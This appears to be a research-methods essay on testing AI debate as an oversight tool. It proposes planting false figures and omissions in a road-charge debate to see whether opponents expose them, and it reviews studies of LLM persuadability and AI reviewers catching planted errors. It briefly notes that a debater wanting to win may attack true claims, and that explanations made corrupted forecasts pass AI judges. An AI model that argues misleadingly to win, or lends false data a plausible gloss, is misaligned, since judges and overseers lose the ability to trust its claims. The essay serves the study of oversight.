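*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) varied the content of arguments within a contest. The same AI model argued both sides of a legal case, but only one side received a summary of the arguments from the real case. That side won more often in all eight combinations of advocate and judge, although the effect was small. The other side could still come up with its own legal arguments, so the test compares better content with worse.

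Liu and colleagues did the reverse, adding rhetoric while leaving the story's evidence alone. Their longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, so style was not all that changed. Of their four tricks, length had the largest estimated effect, at 11 points, though none was statistically significant on its own.

A good judge might favour the charge less after an emptied speech than after no speech at all, because a supporter who cites no study may have none to cite.

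### Errors that only an opponent could expose

Planted errors test whether rivals correct each other and whether judges notice. Suppose the supporter claims in its opening case that traffic in the zone sped up by 21%, but the figure in the file of studies is 11%. The judges can't see the file, and only a debate has an opponent who can read the claim, check it and correct it.

The experimenter would run each condition with the false figure and again with the true one. If the false figure raised support by eight points in double consultancy but only two in debate (again, invented numbers), the replies would have removed most of its effect. This would be evidence of better judgment even without an answer key for the main question, because nobody should favour a road charge because of a wrong number.

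The test needs many judges because it compares two differences. Distinguishing an eight-point difference from a two-point one would take about 2,200 judges in each of four cells. Asking judges how much traffic sped up would require fewer of them, since the false figure should affect that answer far more than it affects the overall verdict.

No published experiment appears to have planted an error in a policy argument and compared debate with the other conditions, but researchers have used planted errors in related work. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) offers a collection of long solutions with marked errors for studies of debate and criticism. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) randomly varied the errors an AI assistant made while helping people report illegal content. It also included an unaided group and a form of help called evaluative AI, which generally gives evidence for and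 against each option instead of a recommendation.

Planting faults in a study can reveal harms that ordinary data would miss, as Lukassen and colleagues' last experiment shows. They corrupted the data behind some forecasts to make those forecasts unreliable. With ordinary data, AI judges correctly accepted 95% of forecasts without an explanation and 98% with one. With corrupted data, the judges caught 30% of the bad forecasts without an explanation and only 15% with one. The explanations had made the corrupted numbers sound reasonable, and there was no critic to object.

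A debate study should include omissions as well as false statements. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best caught 71 and the worst 30. Together they caught 93, and all seven they missed were omissions. In a debate, the supporter could cite the early 15% gain in traffic speed without mentioning that it later shrank to about 10%. A reader who sees only the supporter's text is unlikely to notice, but an opponent with the file could.

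Litvak did not count false alarms, which are a particular concern in debate because a debater who wants to win may attack true claims too. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) suggests a remedy by comparing AI reviews of papers after edits that break the reasoning with reviews after harmless edits. In the road-charge study, a harmless edit might reword the supporter's description of the 11% gain without changing the number. If the opponent attacks the harmless version as strongly as the false one, and judges are equally persuaded, the debate is not helping them find errors.

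According to the same work, AI reviewers can catch some planted errors by recalling background knowledge. An AI judge that learned the 11% figure in training doesn't need an opponent to point out the error, so the planted error should concern a fact the judge is unlikely to know. The experimenter must tell human judges afterwards which figure was false, because some may have a real road charge to vote on.
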